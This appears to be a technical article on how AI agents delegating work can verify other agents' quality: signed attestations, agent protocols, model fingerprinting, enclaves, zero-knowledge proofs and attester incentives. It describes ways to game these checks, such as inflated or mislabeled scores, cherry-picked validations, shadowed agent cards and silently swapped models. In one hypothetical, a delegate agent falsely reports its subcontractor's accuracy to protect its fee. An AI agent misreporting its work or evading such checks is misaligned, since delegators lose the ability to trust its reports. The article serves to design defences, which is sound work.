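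The coordinators did about as well as random choice, but reviewers exaggerating their ability was probably not the main reason. The commercial reviewer overrated itself the most but got only about 5% of the work, while the general reviewer, whose self-ratings were accurate on average, got 57%. The legal reviewer was at a disadvantage because its instructions made it quote several days, while the coordinator had a 12-hour deadline. When the researchers relaxed that deadline, wrong assignments fell from 23 out of 30 to 6.

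Giving the coordinator a written list of attested abilities reduced wrong assignments from 23 to 16. Unlike the simulated router, this coordinator had to read the attestations and decide how much weight to give them, and it still passed over the legal reviewer more than half the time. Across all conditions, the models' rates of wrong assignment ranged from 17% to 92%.

### A false mark of verification

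The name "provenance paradox" comes from an earlier experiment that did not involve routing. *LDP* (Prakash, 2026) introduced the LLM Delegate Protocol, a format for messages between agents that can include a confidence score and a note on whether anyone has verified the result. The experiment tested whether this information helps a model combine three delegates' answers into one. It used 15 tasks, and the delegates were small models running on a laptop-class machine. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the combined answers from 1 to 10.

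| Information given with the answers | Average grade (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Accurate confidence and verification status | 7.65 ± 1.21 |
| None | 7.85 ± 1.84 |
| One delegate's confidence raised to 0.99 and marked as verified | 6.85 ± 2.66 |

Prakash concludes that self-reported confidence without verification is worse than no confidence score. But the experiment gave the combining model both an inflated score and a false statement that someone had checked it. It therefore tested a false attestation, and cannot show how much harm the inflated score would have done by itself.

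The lower average with false information could easily be due to chance. It is 1.00 point below the average with no information, and the reported spreads imply a standard error of about 0.84 for that difference. That gives a *t* statistic of 1.2 and a *p*-value of about 0.24, so a gap at least this large would occur in roughly one experiment in four even if false information had no effect. The gap between false and accurate information is 0.80 points, with a *p*-value of about 0.30. A task-by-task comparison might be more sensitive, but the published averages don't allow one.

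The change in spread is harder to attribute to chance. Grades varied more than twice as much with the false mark as with accurate information. If grades were roughly normally distributed, a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, though grades on a ten-point scale may not be, which makes this estimate less reliable. Results from 15 tasks suggest that the false mark made the combined answers less predictable, and it may also have made them worse on average.

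## How does an attestation of quality work, and which agent protocols carry one?

Attestation lets a router rank candidates by outside test results instead of by their owners' claims. It takes several steps, and most current agent protocols support only some of them.

### From test to routing decision

Suppose the owner of extraction agent B wants to show that B reads quarterly reports accurately, and asks a testing company to act as attester. The attester first chooses a task family, a group of tasks so similar that success on some predicts success on the rest. Extracting revenue figures from quarterly reports in English would be a sensible family. Finance would be too broad, because an agent can be good at reading tables and bad at valuing companies.

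The attester then gives B 400 reports and compares B's answers with figures the attester already knows to be right. An answer counts as correct only if every figure matches. B gets 340 right, a score of 0.85. The attester records the score along with B's name and version, the test and the date, and signs the record.

Routers also need to find the attestation. The attester can publish it on its own website, or B's owner can attach it to the agent card. Either works because the signature would reveal any change to the text. But an owner who controls publication can hide poor results, so delegators learn more if the attester publishes every result.

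When a task arrives, the router checks that the signature is valid, that the attestation has not expired, that the attester has not withdrawn it, and that the tested skill matches the task. If any check fails, the router should give the score no more weight than a self-reported one. Otherwise, it combines the score with other information about the candidates and sends the task to the best one.

An attester sometimes has to revoke an attestation before it expires, for example when it finds a marking error, learns that the owner had seen the answers, or learns that the owner has replaced the model behind the agent. It cannot recall copies already in circulation, so it has to publish a list of withdrawn attestations for routers to consult. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, count slow or fragile revocation among the main weaknesses of signed credentials, because a credential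 can stay valid after the good behaviour it certified has stopped. Short lifetimes limit how long a bad attestation can be used, but the attester then has to test more often.

### What a signature proves

The attester signs digitally with two linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. A program combines the private key with the exact text of the attestation to produce the signature, a short string of characters. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text, but only the holder of the private key can produce a new signature. If B's owner changes the score from 0.85 to 0.95, the check fails.

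The check compares exact characters, so a signature fails if another program stores the same agent card with its fields in a different order or with different spacing. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* therefore requires both sides to first rewrite the card in a standard form, with fields in alphabetical order and no unnecessary spaces. They also leave out the signature, which can't be part of the text it signs.

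A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular private key signed this exact text, but not that the text is true. It also doesn't prove who holds the key, so the delegator needs some other way to learn that the key belongs to the attester.

A verifiable credential is a standard format for a signed statement that an issuer makes about somebody else. It works much like a diploma, which a university issues, the graduate carries, and an employer can check without knowing the graduate. A well-designed credential also contains the agent's public key, so the router can send the agent a random number to sign. An impostor that has only copied the file will fail this test because it lacks the matching private key. Hu and Rong warn that impersonation becomes possible if the credential isn't tied to a key in this way. However, the test shows only that the agent holds the right key, and the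 owner could have put a different model behind it.

Credentials are especially useful when the agents are language models, because something in a model's input may lead it to claim abilities it lacks. Hu and Rong point out that a prompt cannot produce a valid third-party credential.

*Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, distinguishes attestation from evidence, which anyone can verify without trusting the party that produced it. A cryptographic hash of a file, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, is evidence because anyone with the file can recompute it. The statement that B got 340 reports right is an attestation, and its value depends on who made it. The attester could let delegators recount the 340 by publishing the reports, B's answers and the marking rule. But then owners could train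 their agents on those reports, which would make the test useless for later candidates.

### The fields of an attestation

An attestation needs enough detail to stop an owner from using a true result in a misleading way.

| Field | Example for agent B | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | extract.example.com, version 2.3.0 | Another agent could use the score, or B's owner could keep using it after a change of model |
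| Skill | Revenue figures from quarterly reports in English | The owner could use the score to win quite different work |
| Test | Name and version of the test, conditions and marking rule | A score from an easy test would look as good as one from a hard test |
| Sample size | 400 reports | A lucky result on a few tasks would look as reliable as a long test |
| Score | 340 correct, or 0.85 | Routers could not rank the agents that passed |
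| Date and expiry | Tested 3 November 2026, valid for three months | The owner could present an old result as current |
| Attester and signature | The testing company's name and its signature | The owner could write or alter the attestation |

Sample size is easy to leave out because the score looks complete without it. But an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks has about a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right, while it would practically never get 340 out of 400. Its owner could pay for several ten-task tests and publish the best one.

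The description of the test should cover its conditions as well as its questions. An agent allowed three attempts or 50,000 tokens per report will probably score higher than it would under the 5,000-token limit in Prakash's example request.

The signature has to cover all the fields together. If the score and its date had separate signatures, somebody could combine an old score with a new date, as Hood (2026) explains in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, an early draft for another agent protocol. Hood also tells recipients to reject any undated score, since they could not know whether it was current.

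How soon a score should expire depends on what it measures. Hood's draft recommends using scores no more than 24 hours old for read-only requests and no more than 30 seconds old for purchases. Those limits make sense for a rating of recent behaviour, which can change suddenly if someone takes over the agent. But nobody could repeat a 400-report test every 30 seconds, and an agent's ability to read tables rarely changes that fast unless its owner changes the model or the instructions. A new version is therefore a better reason to expire a quality score than its being a few minutes old.

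### Four kinds of claim

Prakash added a field to the LLM Delegate Protocol (LDP) that records where a quality score came from. It has four possible values.

| Claim type | Who measured the quality |
|---|---|
| Self-claimed | Nobody outside; the delegate reports its own score |
| Runtime-observed | The delegating system, from the delegate's recent work, with the newest results counting most |
| Issuer-attested | A trusted third party, such as an organisation's evaluation service, which must give its identity and the date |
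| Externally benchmarked | An outside benchmarking service, with a standard set of tasks |

Scores of the last two types are attestations if the party that measured them also signs them. Using a standard set of tasks makes scores easier to compare across agents. Each label applies to one skill, so an agent can have a benchmarked score for writing code and only a self-reported one for creative writing. LDP has separate labels for finished work, which record whether the delegate itself, another agent, a tool or a person has checked the result.

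Prakash argues that a router is immune to the provenance paradox if it accepts only issuer-attested and externally benchmarked scores. This is true only if the labels and the scores can be trusted, and LDP doesn't yet provide a way to check either. Prakash lists signatures for claims, rules for identifying issuers and rules for expiry as future work. Until LDP has these, an owner who inflates a score to 0.95 can also label it "issuer-attested". That would be worse than a plain self-reported score if the router gave extra weight to the label.

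The rule also discards useful information. A delegator that has checked 200 of an agent's reports knows a lot about that agent, and has no reason to ignore that knowledge because the score is labeled "runtime-observed". Weighting each score by the evidence behind it makes more sense.

### A routing example

Suppose the router must choose among three extraction agents, A, B and C. A's owner claims a score of 0.95 but provides no test. An attester has tested B on 400 reports, and B got 340 right. The delegator has given C 20 reports and found that C got 18 right.

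Before it sees any results, the router assumes that each candidate is average. Random choice in Prakash's simulation gave a mean quality of 0.68, which can serve here as the average success rate. The router also has to decide how firmly to hold this assumption. Suppose it gives the average the same weight as 20 tasks. Each candidate then starts with 13.6 imaginary successes in 20 imaginary tasks (20 × 0.68), and the router adds the real results:

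estimate = (13.6 + successes) ÷ (20 + tasks)

| Agent | Type of score | Stated score | Results the router counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Self-reported | 0.95 | None | 13.6 ÷ 20 = 0.68 |
| B | Attested | 0.85 | 340 of 400 | 353.6 ÷ 420 = 0.84 |
| C | Runtime-observed | 0.90 | 18 of 20 | 31.6 ÷ 40 = 0.79 |

B wins the task although its stated score is the lowest of the three. B's 400 results almost completely outweigh the starting assumption, while C's 20 results carry only as much weight as the assumption. The router gives A's claim no weight and treats A as an average agent. A would tie with B only if the router gave the claim as much weight as 30 tested tasks.

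The choice of 20 as the weight affects the result. It suits a pool in which success rates typically differ from the average by about 0.10. The more the agents differ, the less useful the average is for estimating any one agent's rate, and the less weight it should get. In Prakash's pool the typical difference was about 0.16, so the weight should be about 7. B would then lead C by only 0.847 to 0.843, and with a weight of 6 or less C would win.

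The two sets of results also come from different work. The attester chose the reports B was tested on, while C's came from the delegator's own business. The router can allow for this by counting each test task as less than one real task. B stays just ahead even if ten test tasks count as one. But a lower weight doesn't correct for a test that is easier than the real work. If B would get only 79% of the delegator's reports right, rather than 85%, the router's estimate for B is too high and C is probably the better choice.

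A router that always picks the highest estimate could also miss a better agent. If C kept up its success rate and reached 54 out of 60, its estimate would rise to 0.845, overtaking B. But C will never reach 60 tasks if they all go to B, so the router has to send C some work even while its estimate is lower.

### Six ways to trust an agent

Hu and Rong divide the ways in which one agent can come to trust another into six models. Most protocols combine several of them.

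| Trust model | What the delegator relies on | Example for an extraction agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent's description of itself | The owner writes 0.95 on the agent card |
| Brief | A signed credential | A testing company signs the result of 340 out of 400 |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence about what the agent did or which program ran | A processor signs a record of the program that read the report |
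| Stake | A deposit that the agent can lose | The owner forfeits money if the figures are wrong |
| Reputation | Feedback from others | Earlier customers rate the agent |
| Constraint | Limits on what the agent can do | The agent can read the report but cannot send it anywhere |

An attestation of quality is what Hu and Rong call a Brief. They also count credentials that agents issue to themselves as Briefs, but those are only signed self-reports. Their main concerns about Briefs are that an issuer may be careless or corrupt, that a credential may lag behind the agent's behaviour, and that people may rely on a certificate from one area in another. They add that a pass or fail rarely captures how competent an agent is. The attestation's fields for skill, score and date address some of these problems, but they cannot guarantee that the issuer was careful.

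A cryptographic proof and a Brief establish different things. The proof can show that a certain program ran on a certain report, but it is just as valid if that program often misreads tables.

### Protocols that vouch for identity

The best-known agent protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), relies mainly on Claim and Constraint in Hu and Rong's classification. Its agent cards have no field for a quality score. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a technical reference, lists the fields for each skill: an identifier, a name, a description, tags, example requests, input and output formats, and security requirements. An owner who wants to advertise a score of 0.95 has to put it in the free text, as the owner who claimed "94.7% accuracy" did. The specification describes a skill as something the agent is "likely to succeed at", but does not define how likely.

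Owners can choose to sign their cards. The signature protects against shadowing, an attack in which somebody copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the web address, so that tasks go to the attacker. Ordinary web encryption protects the card only while it travels between two computers. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the manual for an agent-building toolkit, notes that a signature remains useful after somebody stores the card or passes it on through a registry.

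But a router must be careful where it gets the public key. The signature may come with a web address for the key, so a forger can supply both a false card and a matching key. The check then succeeds, but it proves only that the forger signed the card. Routers can avoid this problem by keeping their own list of trusted keys, which the specification also allows. Ghumare (2026) likewise explains in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that the signature protects the card's contents, but the delegator must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. A signed card is therefore evidence of identity at most.

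Agent Name Service (ANS) goes further in establishing identity. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company's payment agent that must wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker can register a web domain similar to the supplier's and get a valid certificate for it, because the most common certificates prove only that somebody controls the domain.

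Under ANS, a registration authority checks that the owner controls the domain and issues a certificate for one version of the agent, with a name such as "ans://v1.0.0.sentiment-analyzer.example.com". It then enters the registration in a public log. The log is designed so that anyone can check that an entry is there and that nobody has rewritten or removed earlier ones. If the domain gets a new owner, the authority must revoke the old registration and record the revocation in the log.

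This only partly solves the problem of look-alike domains, because an attacker can register an agent under one it controls. The payment agent still has to know which domain belongs to the supplier. Owners can reduce the uncertainty by adding an identifier for their legal entity, but ANS does not require one.

An attester could use the versioned name to identify exactly which agent an attestation covers. ANS requires a new version for every change to the software, so a score for version 1.0.0 would not automatically apply to 1.0.1. The attester would have to repeat the test after every one-line fix or decide which changes are small enough to keep the old score. The certificate also shows only which version the owner declared, so checking which version is actually running requires other methods.

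Courtney and colleagues leave it to outside attestors, not the registration authority, to judge whether an agent is well run or behaves well. They give security audits, certificates of compliance with health privacy law, and inventories of software components as examples of the attestors' reports that an owner can list in the agent's ANS file. None of these measures how often an agent gets the right answer. The project now belongs to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software. Agent Name Service's home page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, still called the project's published specifications drafts in November 2026.

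*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes adding agents to OpenID Connect, a widely used system for logging in to one website with an account from another. When an agent connects to a service, it presents a signed token that lists its type, model, provider and a number identifying the running copy. The token can also record who delegated the task, through how many other agents, and with what permissions.

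In OIDC-A, "attestation" means cryptographic evidence of where an agent came from and whether anyone has tampered with it, not a score of its quality. A service checks this evidence by comparing measurements of the agent's platform with known good values. OIDC-A lists the agent's abilities as labels, without scores. An optional "trust level" field could hold a rating, but the proposal does not define a scale or a test for it.

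Hu and Rong's classification does not cover ANS or OIDC-A. By their definitions, ANS is mainly a Brief about identity, and OIDC-A combines such a Brief with Proof. They do discuss the Agent Payments Protocol, from Google, PayPal and others. It uses verifiable credentials to show that a user has authorised a purchase, but these do not show whether the agent chose well.

Even identity checks seem to be rare in practice. In April 2026, Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 servers for the Model Context Protocol, which connects language models to outside tools. According to the survey, 99.4% had no cryptographic identity verification, message signing or protection against replayed messages.

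### Protocols that could carry a quality score

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together). The standard has three registries. One gives agents an identity, one collects customers' ratings, and the third, the Validation Registry, stores the results of independent checks. Hu and Rong find elements of every trust model in ERC-8004, though Constraint appears only indirectly.

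Under Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an agent's owner or operator names a validator and provides the data it needs to check the work, including the inputs and outputs. The validator might repeat the job, verify a cryptographic proof or act as a trusted judge. Only that validator can respond, with a number from 0 to 100. A registry stores the response with its date, the validator's address and an optional tag. Anyone can look up how many checks an agent has had and their average result, and can count only the validators they trust.

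Each check concerns a particular piece of work, so it is a check of output. An average over many checks would come close to an attestation of quality, with a score, a sample size and a named attester. But the owner chooses which work to submit. An agent that gets 60 jobs in 100 right could submit 20 of its successes and show an average of 100. Limiting the average to honest validators wouldn't help, since all 20 responses would be correct. The validator would have to choose the tasks itself, as B's attester did.

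The stored record also has no field for the agent's version, so an average can mix results from before and after a model change. The tag could hold a version or a skill, but validators would have to agree on how to use it. According to Ethereum's text, the identity registry cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work.

The Validation Registry was not in regular use in the first half of 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied ERC-8004 on three blockchains from its launch in January to 13 May and found no confirmed deployment of the registry on any main network, where transactions involve real money. According to Quicknode's developer reference *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), the registry ran only on test networks in April while a working group finished the procedure for checks by protected hardware. The standard reached another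 blockchain, 0G, in June, but 0G Labs (2026) named only the identity and reputation registries when it reported this in July. It is unclear whether the Validation Registry has gone live since.

The identity registry has had far more activity, but registration is weak evidence that an agent works. Xiong and colleagues counted more than 170,000 registered agents. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file with at least one address where the agent offered a service.

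Other proposals include third-party scores that measure an agent's risk or behaviour rather than the quality of its work, so an agent could score well and still misread a revenue table. Ethereum's *ERC-8126* describes outside checks of an agent's code, web application and digital wallet, which produce a risk score from 0 to 100. The providers that run these checks could post their results to the Validation Registry, but only the holder of the agent's wallet would see the details. Hood's draft defines a signed behaviour score from 0 to 1, based on factors such as how often the agent exceeded its permissions or budget. New agents start near 0.5.

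None of these protocols includes an attester that tests agents on ordinary tasks and signs the scores. But a testing company could issue B's result as a verifiable credential, and B's owner could list it in B's ANS file. A2A also lets developers add extensions to agent cards, and an extension could carry the score. In both cases, routers and attesters would have to agree on what the fields mean and which tests count for which skills.

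## How can a delegator know that the attested agent is the one doing the work?

An attestation describes the system that took the test. If a different system handles the real task, the score doesn't measure that system's work, even though the attestation is true and its signature is valid. Suppose extraction agent B got 340 of 400 reports right in November while running a large model, and its owner moved it to a cheaper model in December. B still has the same name, web address and private key, so it passes every identity check. The delegator also needs binding, a link showing that the system now answering is the one that was tested.

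### How the system behind a name can change

B's owner can swap the model for another one, usually smaller and cheaper. The owner can also compress the model by storing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, with less precision. This saves memory, often makes the model faster, and tends to change its answers only slightly.

An operator could also keep the same model but change its setup, such as its instructions or tools. Prakash's restricted copy of Claude Haiku, for example, was the ordinary model with one extra instruction. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other savings that a customer cannot see, such as allowing less reasoning before each answer or dropping part of a long input. Dropping input would be serious for an agent that reads long financial reports.

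The system can also change without the owner's knowledge if B uses a model that another company hosts and updates without notice. B's owner would then be advertising an older version's score in good faith.

One name can cover two systems. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, filters screened every prompt, and in Anthropic's own apps the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered the ones they flagged. The apps recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. According to The Batch's *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender*, the combination passed 22.8% of the tasks in one agent test when Fable did all the work, and 17.6% when Opus took over. Anthropic could adjust the filters at any time, so a score for "Claude Fable 5" could become outdated even if the model stayed the same.

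### What outside tests can detect

A delegator can look for changes in an agent by sending it questions and comparing its answers with those of the attested system. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several such methods on models with public weights.

They first trained classifiers to distinguish a model's writing from that of a compressed version, using 10,000 samples from each. Across four models, two kinds of compression and four classifiers, accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than guessing. In earlier work, similar classifiers had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller models of the same series with about 80%. Writing style can therefore reveal that one model has been swapped for another, but apparently not that a model has been compressed.

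Asking the models to identify themselves did not help either, because they could name their family and developer but correctly stated their size or compression less than 5% of the time. A statistical test on the distribution of answers could detect compression in larger models, but it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version.

Ordinary benchmarks also failed to detect most compression, because the scores hardly changed. Llama 3 70B got 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and its compressed version got 77.8%. When the difference is this small, the attested score is still roughly right for the compressed model. But the smaller Llama 3 8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on a mathematics test when compressed, so a delegator cannot assume that compression is harmless.

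Cai and colleagues got a stronger signal from the probabilities that a model assigns to each word it produces. Using these probabilities requires a trusted copy of the model to compare against, and many providers do not release them. Even an honest provider's answers vary with its hardware and software. The researchers compared several providers' answers to 100 questions with those from their own copies of the models, using settings meant to remove randomness, and no provider matched exactly on all of them.

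*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheaper test for relays, which are services that resell access to other companies' models. The test uses five simple prompts that ask the model to pick from a list of options, such as numbers, letters or colours. Different models favour different options, so the frequencies of a model's answers form a kind of fingerprint.

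The auditor collects 1,000 answers to each prompt from a trusted source, then 50 answers to each from the relay. For each prompt, a chi-squared test measures how unlikely the difference between the two sets would be if both came from the same system. The auditor combines the five results into one *p*-value and raises an alarm if it is 0.05 or less.

Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and replaced each with each of the other 15. For most of the 240 swapped pairs, the average *p*-value was between 0.0001 and 0.001, compared with about 0.5 to 0.6 when the right model answered. The hardest pair to distinguish averaged about 0.005. The audit reached the right decision more than 99.5% of the time for the four models they studied more closely. Each audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents, plus 6 to 96 cents to collect the reference answers, which the auditor could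 reuse.

The 99.5% mostly reflects how well the test detects swaps, because the model was the wrong one in 15 of every 16 comparisons. The threshold allows false alarms in about 5% of audits of an honest service, so a delegator that audited an honest agent every day should expect one or two false alarms a month.

Changing the agent's instructions or settings can also set off the alarm, even when the model stays the same. With DeepSeek Flash, moderate changes such as asking for lowercase answers set it off in at least 99% of audits. This partly helps a delegator, because new instructions may also make an attested score out of date. But the alarm doesn't show what changed, and some large changes to the instructions or settings never triggered it. The study also did not include compressed versions of the same model.

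B's delegator would also lack a trusted copy of B to compare with. The attester could solve this by recording B's fingerprint during the test, using questions that suit B's work. Even then, an outside test only samples B's behaviour, so its result holds for other requests only if B treats them the same way.

### Running the test inside protected hardware

Some processors can provide direct evidence of which program they ran. They have a protected area called a trusted execution environment, or enclave, whose contents the computer's operator cannot read or alter. The chip signs a measurement of the program in the enclave, using a key that nobody can extract. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use such enclaves both to test a model and to show that the tested model gave a later answer. Applied to an attester and an agent's owner, their procedure works as follows:

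1. The enclave loads a published program and creates a new pair of keys. The chip signs the measurement of the program together with the public key.
2. The owner and the attester check that the measurement matches the published program. The owner then encrypts the model, and the attester encrypts the test code and questions, so that only the enclave can read them.
3. The enclave decrypts everything, computes a hash of each part and runs the test. It isolates the model and the test code so that neither can tamper with the rest of the program.
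4. The chip signs a statement that ties the hashes of the model, code and questions to the result, and the enclave publishes this statement in a public log.
5. When a customer wants to use the model, another enclave loads it and compares its hash with the one in the log. If they differ, the enclave stops. Otherwise the model answers, and the chip signs a record that links the model and its test result to the customer's request and the answer.

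Checking the hash again when the customer uses the model ties the score to that model. A swapped, compressed or silently updated model would have a different hash, so the score would not apply to it. The procedure also keeps the model secret from the attester and the questions secret from the owner, so the owner cannot train the agent on them.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B in an enclave on Amazon's cloud, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It was slow and expensive, mainly because these enclaves could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs language models. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An ordinary GPU running the uncompressed model produced 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000.

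The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The figure of 21.7 in the paper's summary compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without an enclave, and the enclave itself multiplied the cost by about 2.2. At the prototype's rates, testing B on 400 reports of 5,000 tokens each would cost $116 and take nearly 13 days in the enclave on one machine, compared with $2.40 and under three hours on the GPU.

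Newer GPUs have their own enclaves, which are much faster. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia H100 and found that the enclave reduced throughput by 15% with one request at a time, but by only 3% with 64 at once. Schnabl and colleagues warn that large models can still be a problem, because the GPU enclaves they considered could not span several GPUs.

### What the hardware cannot prove

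Everyone who relies on the signed statement has to trust the maker of the hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on enclaves. Because the chip's signature covers the enclave's software, customers can at least reject statements from versions with known flaws. The attester could also repeat the test on several makers' hardware, so each delegator could choose which maker to trust. But then a flaw in any maker's hardware could leak the model or the questions.

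The delegator also relies on the program in the enclave. Anyone can rebuild it from its published source and check that the measurement matches, but somebody still has to read the source to find any mistakes. The same applies to the attester's code. If the marking rule accepted wrong figures, the chip would sign the inflated score just as it would a correct one.

Proof of what ran therefore doesn't show that it is any good. The signed statement also can't show that the questions resemble the delegator's reports.

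Schnabl and colleagues designed their procedure for models, and applying it to agents is harder. B's instructions and the code of its tools affect its work as much as its weights do, so the owner would have to load them into the enclave too and include them in the hash. A tool that runs on somebody else's computer, such as a currency conversion service, would remain outside the measurement and could change at any time. Each customer session also starts in a fresh enclave with no stored data, so an agent that learns from earlier jobs would need a different design.

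### Proofs that do not depend on hardware

With a zero-knowledge proof, a delegator can rely on mathematics instead of trusting a chip maker. The proof shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data used in it. B's owner would first publish a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. The owner could then prove that a model with this commitment answered 340 of the attester's 400 questions correctly. If a later answer comes with a proof for the same commitment, the same weights must have produced it.

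*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work. A language model consists largely of matrix multiplications, in which every entry of the result is a long sum. The checker can verify a sum without redoing it. In each round, it sends the prover a random number, and the prover's reply has to be consistent with its earlier ones. A prover with a wrong total would almost certainly fail to keep its replies consistent. A sum of about a million terms takes only 20 rounds. For operations that are hard to express as sums and products, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance.

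A proof takes much more computation to produce than to check, because it has to account for every intermediate value in the model. The system described in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) came close to proving a test result directly, by proving that committed weights reach a claimed value of their training objective on text that an auditor chose. For 512 tokens, proving the parts of the computation that the system covers took from 16 seconds for a very small model to 131 seconds for one with 13 billion parameters.

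Newer provers are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved every step of the computation of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving B's answers on all 400 reports would cost about $31 and take 13 hours. That is less than the enclave prototype would cost for a much smaller model, but far more than a GPU enclave would add.

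Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they suit models whose weights are already public. Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the weights and has handled a model with 400 billion parameters. But Solberg notes that it has done so only for 1,024 tokens at a time, too few for most quarterly reports.

| Method | Model | Measured overhead | Hides the weights | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave without a GPU | Llama 3.1 8B | 48 times the price of an ordinary GPU | Yes | Schnabl and colleagues |
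| GPU enclave | Llama 3 8B | 3% to 15% lower throughput | Yes | Cai and colleagues |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 41 to 50 times the computing time | No | Solberg |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | 71 to 93 times the computing time | Yes | Song |

Both provers also replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary model arithmetic involves rounding that differs between machines. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original in 86% of positions. The attester would therefore have to test the whole-number version, and the owner would have to use it for customers, or the proof would tie the score to a model that nobody uses.

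Checking only part of the computation can save a lot of time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a proof that reveals only the values along one path through the network. Preparing it for a 7-billion-parameter model took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof, but the partial proof gives weaker assurance because most of the computation goes unchecked.

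Song's system instead checks randomly chosen pieces of the computation. If a share *σ* of the work is wrong and the proof covers *k* pieces, the chance of catching at least one wrong piece is 1 − (1 − *σ*)ᵏ. Checking 22 pieces gives a 90% chance of detecting a fault that affects a tenth of the work. The system works with the model's normal arithmetic, so the owner doesn't need a special version. However, its default guarantee applies only when at least half of the work is wrong, as it would be if the whole model were swapped. Even for a very small model, proving an answer took about 100 times as long as producing it, so Song suggests proving no more than 1% of answers, chosen at random.

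Like enclaves, these proofs cannot make a poor test informative, and Song explicitly excludes the truth of what outside tools return.

### When the delegate passes work on

Binding becomes harder when an agent delegates part of its task. Suppose a summarizing agent, A, gives a report to B, and B sends the scanned pages to another agent, C. B may have earned its score of 340 out of 400 with C's help. If B later replaces C with a cheaper agent, the score no longer applies, even though B's own model, instructions and code are the same. An enclave that measured only B would not reveal the change.

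A often cannot monitor C directly. Tomašev and colleagues note that A may have no contract with C, and that B may not want to reveal its supplier. They propose that B monitor C and write a signed summary of C's performance, for example that C finished its part with a quality score of 0.87. B sends this summary to A with its own progress report. A then monitors how well B monitors C, and a trusted third party certifies B's monitoring process.

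An honest mistake in B's report passes to A unchanged. Suppose C gets a share *q* of its pages right, and B overlooks a share *m* of C's errors but never rejects a correct page. B then reports a score of *q* + *m*(1 − *q*). If C gets 80% right and B misses 40% of the errors, B reports 0.88. If B misses all of them, it reports 1.00. Careless checking therefore makes C look better, and A cannot tell from the score alone whether C did well or B checked badly.

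B also has a reason to report falsely. A pays B for the whole job, so B could lose its fee or its next task by admitting that C did poor work. B is independent of C, but C's work is part of what B sells to A, so B's report on C is close to a signed self-reported score. The certificate helps guard against honest mistakes because it shows that B can check work properly, but it does not show that B did so this time or reported what it found.

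Longer chains make this worse. If C passes some pages to a fourth agent, D, then A learns about D only what C tells B and B repeats to A. Certifying B's monitoring would not show whether C checks D's work carefully. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that small misunderstandings of the original request can spread down a long chain if each agent carries out its instructions without questioning them.

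A can rely less on B by asking for C's actual output and checking a random sample. Suppose B reports that C gets 95% of pages right when the true figure is 80%. If A checks 20 pages and objects when it finds at least four errors, it has a 59% chance of catching the false report. If C really were right 95% of the time, A would object by mistake less than 2% of the time. C could also run in an enclave and sign its own record of which system did the work, which B could pass on but not alter. A would then no longer need B's word on this, though B might have to reveal its supplier.

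## Why should anyone trust the attester?

Binding can show which system took a test, but not whether the attester marked it fairly or published the result honestly. An attester has no direct interest in winning the delegated task, so its scores should be more trustworthy than the delegate's own. But most attesters need to earn money, and whether they profit from being accurate depends on who hires them.

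### When the tested party pays

Suppose the owner of extraction agent B can choose among five testing companies. If one is known for generous marking, the owner will prefer it and the other four will lose the fee, which pushes scores up even without bribery.

Financial, environmental and food safety auditors also usually work for the firms they audit, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The paper cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

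Delegators could pay for the tests instead, but once one has bought a signed score, the others can copy it for free, so each has reason to wait for somebody else to pay.

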